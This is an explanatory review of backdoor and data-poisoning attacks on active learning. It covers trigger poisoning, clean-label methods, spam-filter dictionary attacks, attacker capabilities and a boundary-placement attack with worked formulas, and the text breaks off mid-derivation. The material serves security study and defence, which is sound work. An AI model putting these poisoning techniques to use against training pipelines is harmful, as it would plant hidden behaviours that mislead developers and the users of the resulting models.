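# The threat model of backdoor attacks on active learning: an attacker who controls part of the unlabeled pool

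## How active learning works and where a backdoor could enter

In active learning, a machine learning model's predictions help decide which training examples people label. Developers use it because labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Speech recordings are easy to gather, for example, but Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, notes that marking the words in one minute of audio takes about ten minutes, and marking the individual speech sounds takes nearly seven hours. An active learning system therefore sends people only the small part of the data that looks most useful for training.

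Anyone who can contribute to the unlabeled data may be able to give the finished model a backdoor by planting the right items. A backdoor is a learned behavior in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, and normal answers otherwise. Whether the attack can work depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

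### The loop

An active learning project starts with a small set of labeled examples and a much larger collection of unlabeled ones, called the pool. It then runs in a cycle:

1. The developer trains a first model on the small labeled set.
2. The model makes a prediction for every item in the pool.
3. An acquisition function, which is a rule for scoring unlabeled items, turns each prediction into a number. The items with the best scores form the next batch.
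4. Annotators label the batch.
5. The developer adds the newly labeled items to the labeled set and retrains the model.
6. The cycle returns to step 2, until the developer stops it.

Settles calls the acquisition function a "query strategy" and the annotator an "oracle", and many later papers do the same. The annotator does not have to be a person. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, covers labeling by people, by language models and by a mix of the two.

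Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial data points from two overlapping groups. A simple classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the remaining points right, compared with 90% when the 30 points were chosen for being hard to classify. The gain was smaller on real text. A classifier that told baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with 30 labeled posts chosen this way and 73% with 30 chosen at random.

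*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing about how they run this loop in practice, and collected details of 33 projects that had used human annotators since 2020. The most common reason to stop was running out of budget (39%), followed by a test of the model on held-out data with trusted labels (30%). The wait between batches ranged from under a minute to a week. The sample probably leans toward people who like active learning, since the researchers emailed about 600 people who had published on it.

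The cycle above is pool-based, meaning that the program ranks the whole collection before it picks anything. In stream-based selection, items arrive one at a time and the program keeps or discards each immediately, for instance by checking whether its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Planted items in a pool compete with every other item for a limited number of places, whereas a stream with a fixed threshold lets through every planted item that scores above it. Settles adds that researchers usually treat the pool as closed, so nothing enters after the loop begins, though the method does not require this. An attacker has to plant everything in advance if the pool is closed, but an open pool lets them add items between rounds, after the model has changed.

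### How the acquisition function scores an item

Most acquisition functions in use measure uncertainty, on the reasoning that a model learns little from a label it would have predicted anyway. Uncertainty sampling was the most common choice in the projects that Romberg and colleagues surveyed, so an attacker who doesn't know the rule has a decent chance of guessing it.

Three versions are common. Both *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, and *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describe all three. For a model that gives each possible class a probability, p₁ is the largest probability, p₂ is the second largest, and so on.

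- Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …). A high value means an uncertain prediction.
- Margin = p₁ − p₂. A low value means an uncertain prediction.
- Least confidence = 1 − p₁. A high value means an uncertain prediction.

A model that sorts images into three classes might give one image the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.186 + 0.105, or about 0.39. For another image it might give 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy is then 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347, or about 1.08, which is close to the three-class maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

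| Prediction | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Uncertain (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

All three rules would select the second image for labeling first, but they can rank other predictions differently. A prediction of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a margin of 0.01, so the margin rule ranks it above both images in the table. Its entropy is 0.74 and its least-confidence score is 0.50, so the other two rules rank it below the second image. An attacker who crafts items to score well under one rule may do worse under another. With only two classes, the three rules give the same ranking, because all three scores then depend on how close the prediction is to fifty-fifty.

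None of these formulas takes into account where an item came from or whether it resembles the rest of the pool. As a result, uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers that sit on the border between classes but are unlike most of the data, a weakness Settles discusses. Developers normally worry that such items waste labeling effort, but an attacker might also manufacture them.

### What a backdoor is

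The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a network to classify U.S. traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training data, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted on each sign, and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the backdoor. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful user might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

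The 90.3% figure is an attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For comparison, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten classes of equal size if the count includes images that really belong to the chosen class.

Gu and colleagues used dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered items also carry false labels. Anyone who looks at the data could catch the attack, since a stop sign labeled as a speed limit is plainly wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) raised this objection in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and proposed an alternative, clean-label poisoning, in which every altered item still carries the label that an honest annotator would give it. The attacker would put the trigger on real speed-limit signs, and the annotator would correctly label them as speed limits.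 If the model comes to treat the trigger as evidence for "speed limit", the attacker can later put it on a stop sign.

The model can usually recognize a speed-limit sign without the trigger, so learning the trigger adds little. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the images to make their ordinary features harder to use. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, overlaid a faint wave pattern on traffic signs, left the labels unchanged, and tested the network with a stronger version of the same pattern. Active learning looks for hard cases, but it may not select a harder image, because the model can be confidently wrong about it, which gives the image a low uncertainty score.

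### Where an attacker could act

There are five places in the loop where someone could introduce a backdoor, and they require quite different access.

The earliest point where a backdoor could enter is the initial labeled set. Zhi and colleagues consider an attack here often infeasible, because it usually takes an insider with access to the original data pipeline. That is reasonable for data a company collected and labeled itself, but less convincing for a downloaded dataset. NIST (2025), the U.S. standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

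An attacker can reach the pool before selection just by submitting items or publishing them where the developer collects data. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can upload files to a shared platform but the labels come from antivirus tools or other outside methods. The attacker does not decide which items the acquisition function picks or how the annotators label them, so a backdoor planted this way normally has to be clean-label.

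An attacker who can alter the selected batch doesn't need to influence selection, because every item in the batch is already going into training. This takes access to the storage or software between the acquisition function and the training run. If the attacker changes an image before labeling, an annotator will still see the altered image, whereas a change made after labeling may go unseen. Mendez calls poisoning before selection "pre-query" and poisoning after selection "post-query", and points out that real attackers usually have no control over the selected samples.

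A dishonest annotator, someone who has broken into an annotator's account, or anyone who can influence a labeling program could tamper with the labels. Mendez lists outside labeling companies as a particular risk. An attacker who controls only the labels cannot add a trigger, such as a yellow square, to an image, and so needs either an accomplice who plants one or a pattern already in the data that can serve as one.

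Finally, the attacker could supply or alter the model itself. Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who was either a company hired to do the training or someone who had uploaded a ready-made model for others to download. They showed that a backdoor can partly survive retraining. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored network for U.S. traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Many active learning projects start from a downloaded model. Most of the projects surveyed by Romberg and colleagues used pretrained language models, typically small ones such as BERT. Seventeen of the 33 also used annotation software with active learning built in, and an attacker who could change that software's code could change the acquisition function as well.

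NIST's taxonomy describes much of this with six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test data and of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit" that records whether the attacker can set labels. It puts the pool and the selected batch under the same heading, control of training data, although controlling each requires very different things of an attacker. The taxonomy does make clear that a backdoor attack needs control at both training and test time, because somebody has to put the trigger into an input after the model is in use.

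### What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker's access to the data is separate from their knowledge of the model, which usually falls into one of three levels. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. A grey-box attacker can submit inputs and see the confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each class. A black-box attacker sees only the predicted class, such as "stop sign".

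For uncertainty sampling, the largest difference in attacker capability is between grey-box and black-box access. Entropy, margin and least confidence all depend only on the class probabilities, so a grey-box attacker who knows the rule can calculate an item's score exactly if the system returns the full set of probabilities and uses the same model to select items. A white-box attacker can do this without sending suspicious queries, and can also use the parameters to find small changes that would raise the score. A black-box attacker cannot calculate any of the three scores and has to look for indirect signs of uncertainty, such as wrong answers. For all three attackers, an item's score can change between rounds because the model is retrained.

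Papers use terms such as "white-box" differently. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and counts some attackers who see confidence scores as black-box. Zhi and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it has access to the model's architecture and parameters, but it cannot see the original training data, so it would be grey-box under NIST's definitions.

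### Why selection matters

When a model trains on a fully labeled dataset, an attacker who alters 0.5% of the data alters 0.5% of what the model learns from. In active learning, these two shares can differ because only part of the pool is labeled. The poisoned share of the labeled data depends on three quantities: the poisoning rate, which is the share of pool items that the attacker has altered; the selection rate, which is the share of those poisoned items that the acquisition function picks; and the fraction of the pool that receives labels.

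Poisoned share of the labeled batch = poisoning rate of the pool × selection rate ÷ fraction of the pool labeled

Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 50 poisoned ones (a poisoning rate of 0.5%), and the budget covers 1,000 labels (10% of the pool). Random selection picks each poisoned item with a probability of 10%, so about 5 of the 50 are selected (usually between 1 and 9). They make up 0.5% of the labeled batch, the same share as in the pool. If the selection rate for poisoned items is 90%, then 45 are selected, and the poisoned share of the batch is 0.5% × 90% ÷ 10%, or 4.5%. To get 45 poisoned items selected at random, the attacker would have to plant about 450.

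This matters because backdoors generally get stronger as the poisoned share of the training data grows. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the network followed the trigger more reliably as that share increased. Attackers can raise the selection rate, as researchers have shown in simulations of an outsider who submits images and queries the model, and of someone who holds a copy of it.

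The acquisition function can also make poisoned items less likely to be selected. Adding a trigger changes the model's prediction, sometimes making the model more confident. In one test by Zhi and colleagues on small pictures of clothing, the researchers did not tune the poisoned images to look uncertain, and the entropy rule picked 2.0% of them, compared with 12.8% for random choice. At the 2.0% rate, one of the 50 poisoned items in the example would reach the annotators.

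The formula describes only the labeled batch. If the project began with 1,000 clean labeled examples, the 45 poisoned items make up 2.25% of the combined training set. The timing of their selection also matters. If the 1,000 new labels come in ten rounds of 100, and the poisoned items all rank near the top at the start, they would fill 45 of the first 100 places. The backdoor would then influence the model early and heavily, but the annotators would also see a strange first batch, with nearly half the images coming from a single class.

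## Arguments from spam filtering and backdoor research that shaped the attacker

Most studies of backdoors in active learning assume an attacker who can write some of the pool but cannot set the labels. Security researchers had described much of this attacker by 2011, largely by studying spam filters, where the spammer writes the message and someone else decides whether it is spam. Backdoor research started in 2017 with a far more powerful attacker, who controlled the labels and even the training, and took about two years to adopt similar limits on the attacker.

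### Attacks on training data

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up a taxonomy that much later work built on, including the first attacks on active learning itself. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a network and classifies each event as normal or as an intrusion. They classified attacks by three properties:

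- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the system for weaknesses.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

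In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues kept these properties and added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information. They also described an attack as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one method for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the system receives after training.

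In these terms, a backdoor is a causative integrity attack that uses both methods, since the attacker first plants the trigger and later shows it to the trained model. Its specificity is harder to classify, because the trigger should work on almost any input, which sounds indiscriminate, but it always leads to one chosen answer. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2018) separate these two aspects by adding a property for whether the attacker wants one particular wrong class or any error.

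Huang and colleagues' account of an attacker's limits matters more for active learning. In their insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of items with any content, while in their alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only by a limited amount. Someone who submits images to a pool fits the insertion model. Huang and colleagues also assumed that outsiders can usually create only malicious items, such as spam. That assumption does not hold for image pools, where a stranger can submit an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign, and clean-label backdoors depend on the attacker being able to submit images that really belong to their class.

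The assumption that the attacker cannot set labels came from thinking about who uses a spam filter. Huang and colleagues considered a filter that serves one person or a small organization, and found it hard to believe that such users would mislabel their own mail on purpose, so the attacker would have to fool them. Users are difficult to trick into marking spam as legitimate, but they might well mark a scrambled message with spam-like elements as spam. The researchers noted that web-based mail is different because many of its users may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately. A developer who lets strangers do the labeling therefore cannot rely on the assumption.

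Barreno and colleagues warned that an adversary can shape each change in a system that keeps learning, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues describe a test of this on a program that looked for unusual traffic in a large network. The attacker wanted to hide a later flood of traffic, so they added meaningless traffic during training to make large swings look normal. An attacker who could see only the traffic at their own entry point raised average traffic by 10% for one week, which increased the share of attacks the program missed from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower version, the attacker added a little more traffic each week. Before each retraining, the operators deleted everything the program had flagged, but each retrained version flagged less.

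Active learning has a similar loop, because the current model helps decide what the next model learns from. But here the attacker needs the acquisition function to select the poisoned items, whereas the added traffic entered the training data only if the detector did not flag it.

### The dictionary attack

The best worked-out example from this period is an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). The researchers assumed that the attacker could add messages to the training set and write their bodies but not their headers, and that the victim would always label these messages as spam. They noted that the labeling restriction weakened their attack, since messages labeled as legitimate could have helped spam reach the inbox.

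The attacker sends emails that contain a huge list of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter comes to associate all those words with spam. SpamBayes gives every word a raw score, which simplifies to:

Spam score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a rare word appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 attack emails, the word appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, compared with 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. The same emails would raise the score of a word that appears in 40% of legitimate mail and 4% of spam only from 0.09 to 0.13. SpamBayes then pulls scores based on few messages toward a preset value. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear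 in the next email, but most emails contain several, so poisoning all rare words at once affects a lot of mail.

In the experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online discussion posts, which worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. They made up 1% of the training set and entered it without a selection step. The researchers acknowledged that measuring the attack by its share of emails understates how much text the attacker supplied. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages put together.

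A more precise version used part of the content of one email that the attacker wanted to block, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails in an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defense that tests whether training on a message makes the filter worse on a sample of known mail. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message without flagging any ordinary spam, but it could not distinguish the more precise attack from ordinary spam. Backdoors present the same difficulty because they cause damage only on inputs that the defender doesn't have.

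The dictionary attack only requires the attacker to predict the label. This is usually easy because, as Biggio and Roli point out, even an attacker with no access to a model knows roughly what it is for. Someone who sends a picture of a stop sign to a traffic-sign project can be fairly sure how an honest annotator will label it. But the dictionary attack only makes the filter reject good mail. A spammer who wants a backdoor needs the model to associate a trigger with legitimate mail, and if nobody will mislabel the spam, the spammer has to plant the trigger in messages that really are legitimate.

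### How backdoor research gave up control of the labels

Gu and colleagues, whose yellow square on stop signs became the standard example of a backdoor, took the technique of poisoning from this earlier literature, citing Huang and colleagues, but dropped the limits on the attacker. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models that took little compute to train, so they could reasonably assume that the defender did the training. Deep networks took enough compute that many people paid someone else to train them, so Gu and colleagues gave the attacker control of the images, the labels and the training procedure.

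Their tests on handwritten digits show how much this helped. They put a small bright mark in the corner of some training images and labeled each of those digits as the next one up, so that a marked 3 became a 4. The trained network mislabeled more than 99% of marked test images in the same way, while its average error on clean images was slightly lower than that of a network trained on unaltered data. The attack succeeded even when only 10% of the training images had the mark. In some runs, though, the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the network learn the backdoor, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

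In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) removed the attacker's control of training and all knowledge of the model and its training data. Their attacker could only add a few images to a face recognition system's training set, but still chose the labels. To let one person pass as another, the researchers added five slightly varied copies of the impostor's photograph, labeled as the victim, to a dataset of about 600,000 images. They needed 57 images to let anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses pass as the victim, with an attack success rate above 90%.

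They also made the sunglasses hard to see in the training images by blending them in faintly:

Altered pixel = α × sunglasses pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel

With α set to 0.2 for training, a person looking through the data would have trouble spotting the glasses. The attacker could then wear the real glasses in front of the camera, which corresponds to an α of 1, and 57 images still gave a success rate above 90%.

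The 57 images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up more than a tenth of a typical victim's training images, because the dataset covers 1,283 people and averages fewer than 470 photographs of each. The system also drew the same number of images for each person in every round of training, so the size of the whole dataset did little to protect the victim.

Chen and colleagues justified their threat model with the example of an insider. Companies often have their own staff collect and label data, and one dishonest or compromised employee could add a few dozen images with false labels. This scenario is reasonable for a company badge system, but an insider who can assign false labels is a different attacker from a stranger who uploads images for someone else to label.

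The last step was clean-label poisoning. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner and colleagues first tried the obvious version, putting Gu and colleagues' corner pattern only on images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attack mostly failed, with a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes even when the pattern was on 25% of the chosen class's images.

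### Why a model can learn a correctly labeled trigger

A network learns little from an image that it already classifies correctly with high confidence. With the usual training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label, the correction to the model's raw score for that label is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives a photograph of a dog a 20% chance of being a dog, the correction is eighty times as large as if it gives the photograph a 99% chance. The model therefore barely learns to associate a trigger with the correct label when the trigger is on an easy image.

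Turner and colleagues solved this by making the images hard to classify. In their more effective method, the attacker trains a separate model and searches for the change to the image that most increases that model's error, keeping the change small enough that a person still sees a dog. The attacker then adds the trigger. The altered image contains features that the network associates with another class, so the trigger is the most reliable clue that the label is "dog".

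With 75 such images, or 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300 images. Random flipping and cropping, which developers often use to vary their training images, made a trigger in one corner nearly useless until the researchers copied it into all four corners.

Two further tests support their explanation. They poisoned 300 car images and tracked the network's error on them throughout training. The error was low with the trigger present and stayed high with it removed, so the network was relying on the trigger to recognize those cars. They also tried adding random noise to images in place of the calculated changes. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot hurt it. They think a network trained on images with nothing recognizable in them learns to use the trigger only when it has no other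 evidence, whereas in a real attack the trigger has to outweigh a clear picture of something else.

Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and how the developer would train it. They also tested an attacker who worked out the changes using images from a different dataset and a very different kind of network. This attack was weaker but still did much better than adding the trigger alone.

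Barni and colleagues, in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, assumed no knowledge of the model and did not make the images harder. They relied on a trigger that the network could easily detect, and on a lot of poisoned images. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a faint ramp that brightened the image gradually from left to right:

Brightness added to column j = j × Δ ÷ number of columns

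With Δ set to 30 and 28 columns, the ramp adds about 1 unit of brightness at the left edge and 30 at the right. It covers the whole image, but a person hardly notices it on a dark background. When the ramp was on 20% of the training images of the chosen digit, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 77% across the four digits with reported figures. At 40%, it ranged from 69% to 91%, and making the ramp stronger at test time raised it to between 90% and 99%. Below 20%, the attack quickly stopped working. The ramp also worked poorly on photographs of traffic signs, whose backgrounds vary too much, so the researchers switched to a wave pattern.

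The attacker also has to avoid poisoning too many images in a class. If nearly all of the class's training images carry the trigger, the network may fail to recognize the class without it, as happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy on that class would notice the failure.

Barni and colleagues' results suggest why the selection rate matters so much in active learning. The earlier example had a pool of 10,000 items, 50 of them poisoned, and a budget of 1,000 labels. If there are ten classes of equal size and selection is random, about 5 poisoned items receive labels, making up roughly 5% of the labeled items in the attacker's class. If the selection rate is 90%, 45 poisoned items receive labels and make up roughly 32%. The ramp worked in a range that includes 32% but starts well above 5%. This comparison is a rough guide, because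 the digit experiments used about 6,000 images per class, and a network might respond differently to a few dozen.

Both clean-label studies kept the labels correct mainly for stealth. Turner and colleagues' attacker could inject images with any label. Barni and colleagues ruled out changing labels, but added that the attacker would have no interest in doing so anyway. In both studies, the poisoned images went straight into training with labels that were already known. An attacker who adds images to an unlabeled pool can't be sure that they will be used in training or know in advance what labels they will get.

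### Where the pool attacker fits in later frameworks

By 2018 researchers were making so many different assumptions about attackers that their results were hard to compare. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing every attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. An outsider who submits images to a pool would be described along these dimensions as follows.

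| Dimension | What it covers | An outsider who submits images |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which properties of the input the attacker knows | All of them, if the model works directly on pixels |
| Algorithm | How much the attacker knows about the learning method | Varies, and the attacker may have to practice on a substitute model |
| Instances | Which labeled training examples the attacker has | Public data or their own, but probably not the developer's |
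| Leverage | Which properties of the input the attacker can change | Every pixel of their own images |

Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to check earlier work. They found, for example, that Gu and colleagues had stated what their attacker knew and controlled on each one, but had tested the effect of only two, algorithm and leverage.

Suciu and colleagues assumed that the attacker never controls labels, rather than making label control a fifth dimension. Their reason applies directly to active learning. Someone who writes malware can supply a sample to the makers of a malware detector, but the makers' engineers decide whether to label it malicious. The attack the researchers designed for this situation has no trigger and aims to get one particular item misclassified. To sneak a malicious Android app past a detector, the attacker takes harmless apps and adds some of the malicious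 app's features, such as permission to read the user's contacts. Copying more features reduces the number of apps the attacker needs, but it raises the risk that the virus scanners supplying the labels will label the altered apps malicious. Anyone planting difficult images in a pool faces the same trade-off with annotators.

FAIL does not cover the acquisition function either, although it would fit naturally under algorithm knowledge. Suciu and colleagues did consider that the defender might filter out some poisoned items before training, so they had the attacker make extra ones. An attacker can compensate for a low selection rate in the same way.

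The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks along seven dimensions. The first is whether the attacker modifies labels, inputs or both, and the survey puts most backdoor attacks in the group that modifies both. The pool attacker modifies only inputs, and attacks of that kind form a smaller and more demanding branch of the research.

Under NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the U.S. government's taxonomy, the pool attacker has partial control of the training data, subject to a label limit, and controls some test inputs. NIST states the label limit explicitly, while it is only implicit in FAIL.

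### From an entry point to a usable attack

These arguments help developers identify ways an attacker could get in. A developer can tell from a diagram of the system that an outsider can get correctly labeled examples containing triggers into the training data if strangers can add to the pool and honest people label whatever the acquisition function selects. Assuming a very powerful attacker is also sometimes useful. Biggio and Roli recommend testing against an attacker who knows everything, because the result gives an upper limit on the damage to expect.

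The early experiments did not test whether an attacker could get data into the training set, so they don't show how often anyone could carry out such an attack. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attack emails would reach the training set and did not consider a user who looks through the data and deletes them. Chen and colleagues wrote that an insider could easily add a few dozen images, but their experiments began with the images already in the training set. Estimating how common such attacks might be would require knowing how much of a real pool outsiders write, whether anyone checks it, and who would gain from a backdoor.

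The dictionary attack is a useful test case because it requires little more than the ability to send email. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, noted that a 2004 report had described something very similar and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. This is one person's impression, and large mail services have since reported attempts to corrupt their filters. Still, spammers had apparently shown little interest in an easy attack that worked well in experiments.

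## First experiments on small classifiers and the criticism of their assumptions

The earliest attacks on active learning had no triggers. The attackers added items to the pool to make the model less accurate, or to make it need more labels to become accurate. Barreno and colleagues would call these availability attacks, whereas a backdoor is an integrity attack. Both kinds of attacker need the acquisition function to pick their items, and the early experiments show how that can happen in models simple enough to draw.

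### Attacking the choice of what to label

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, modeled the attack as a game and tested an adding attack and a deleting attack. They targeted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each feature of an item as separate evidence for a class. Both attacks lowered the learner's sampling efficiency, so it benefited less from the labels it requested. An outsider who submits images can add items but usually can't delete other people's, because deletion requires access to the developer's storage or the source of the data.

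Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because people constantly try to evade security classifiers and developers therefore keep needing labels for new material. In a paper on malware, Brad Miller and colleagues (2015) noted that the antivirus company McAfee was receiving over 300,000 malicious program files a day. If an analyst could review 100 files a day, covering them all would take 3,000 analysts. Brad Miller tested a system that sends only selected files to a human reviewer in his thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*. The data included more than a million files over two and a half years, and reviewing a small fraction of them appreciably improved detection.

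The people trying to evade the classifier also write part of the pool. Brad Miller and colleagues warned that active learning worsens some known weaknesses of machine learning and adds others through its own assumptions. For example, uncertainty sampling treats a hard item as an informative one, which is reasonable only if nobody made the item hard on purpose. Active learning also usually assumes that the pool resembles the data the model will face later and that annotators label every item correctly.

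Their example used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight line and leaves the widest possible gap between the line and the nearest examples. The model is least certain about points close to the line, so uncertainty sampling picks the closest one. David J. Miller, Hu and colleagues later rebuilt the example in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) to criticize it. They describe the data as two round clouds of points in a plane, centered at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), for which the best dividing line is the vertical axis. In every round, the attacker added a point near the current line, choosing the one that would reduce accuracy the most once labeled. The learner picked that point, which made the classifier less accurate.

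### What the 2014 attacker had to know

David J. Miller and colleagues called it wholly unrealistic, even for an insider, to assume that this attacker knew the true distribution of the data, meaning the exact probability of every combination of features and class. Anyone with that knowledge could write down the best possible classifier without training one. The assumption is easy to overlook in a two-dimensional example, where the experimenters generate the data themselves and so know the distribution.

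David J. Miller and colleagues also suspected that the attack depended on labeling errors. They found the 2014 paper unclear on this point, but read it as allowing the annotator to give the attacker's points labels that disagreed with the best dividing line. Such labels would help the attacker a great deal. If a point lies to the right of the vertical axis and the annotator assigns it to the left-hand class, retraining pulls the line toward the wrong place, whereas the correct label would push it back. They thought frequent mistakes of this kind were unlikely in practice. Two years later, in a broader review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (David J. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), they granted that the assumption is reasonable if the annotator is unreliable or is an insider.

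They also complained that the 2014 learner had no defenses. A human annotator who can't classify an item may reject it, and many systems have an "unknown" category for such items. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes could be handled the same way. A message containing 90,000 words looks odd even for spam, and if it went into an "unknown" category, it would never affect how the filter identifies spam. The researchers also expected a program that detects unusual items to catch the points near the line, but they left testing this to future work. Such a program would be hard to use in active learning, because unusual items are often the ones a developer most wants labeled.

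### How many probes it takes to learn the boundary

The attacker in the 2014 work also knew the exact classifier after every round. An outsider would have to relearn it each time by probing (submitting inputs and recording the answers) and finish before the next label changed the model. David J. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the number of probes grows with the number of features, and that image and document classifiers can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

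With one feature, the boundary is a single threshold, and the attacker can find it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten probes narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. A linear boundary in many dimensions has roughly one adjustable number per dimension, and the attacker has to pin down each of them. If a probe returns only one of two classes, it provides at most one bit of information, which gives a rough minimum:

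Probes needed ≈ number of dimensions × log₂(1 ÷ allowed error)

For 64 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.0001, this is 64 × 13.3, or about 850 probes. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) used active learning to steal a model, with the attacker as the learner and the victim's prediction service as the annotator. Copying a linear classifier for 64-pixel images of digits to that accuracy took 900 queries, close to the calculated figure, and would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. When the service gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, the attack took 36,546 queries, or $3.65.

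If the number of queries per feature stays the same, a linear classifier with 784 features would take about 11,000 queries ($1.10), and one with 100,000 features about 1.4 million ($141). The 2017 criticism is therefore right about the growth in queries, but the price would rarely stop someone attacking a linear model. Time might, if the model retrains after every label, but Romberg and colleagues found waits of up to a week between batches, which would leave plenty of time. An attacker could also start from the previous round's estimate, since one new label usually moves the boundary only a little.

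A developer might notice the probing. David J. Miller and colleagues made this objection to an earlier model-stealing attack, whose random queries would be easy to flag because they looked nothing like real data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also let their attacker make up arbitrary inputs. Deep networks have far more complicated boundaries than small classifiers, and Miller and colleagues thought that copying a large network might take orders of magnitude more queries. But an attacker doesn't need the whole boundary to find out whether the model is uncertain about one image, and later attackers queried the model about individual images instead.

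### An attack with honest labels

David J. Miller and colleagues then built an attack that relied on neither labeling errors nor knowledge of the true distribution. They kept the linear support vector machine and the two clouds of points. The learner started with 10 labeled points and a pool of 190, requested one label per round, and retrained after each. The annotator always labeled points according to the best dividing line, the vertical axis.

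At the start of each round, the attacker takes every point in the pool and the labeled set and moves it by the shortest route onto the classifier's current line. If the line is w·x + b = 0, where w holds the weights and b is an offset, the calculation is:

New point = x − ((w·x + b) ÷ |w|²) × w

Suppose the classifier's current line is slightly tilted, with w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. The point (2, 0) moves to (0.4, −0.8), which is on the line, where the model is most uncertain. The point is still to the right of the vertical axis, so the annotator correctly assigns it to the right-hand class.

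This gives the attacker a large set of maximally uncertain candidates, from which they add the least useful one to the pool. Usefulness here means expected utility, the model's own estimate of how accurate it would be after learning the item's label. Since the label is still unknown, the estimate averages over both possibilities:

Expected utility = p(class 1) × estimated accuracy if the label is class 1 + p(class 2) × estimated accuracy if the label is class 2

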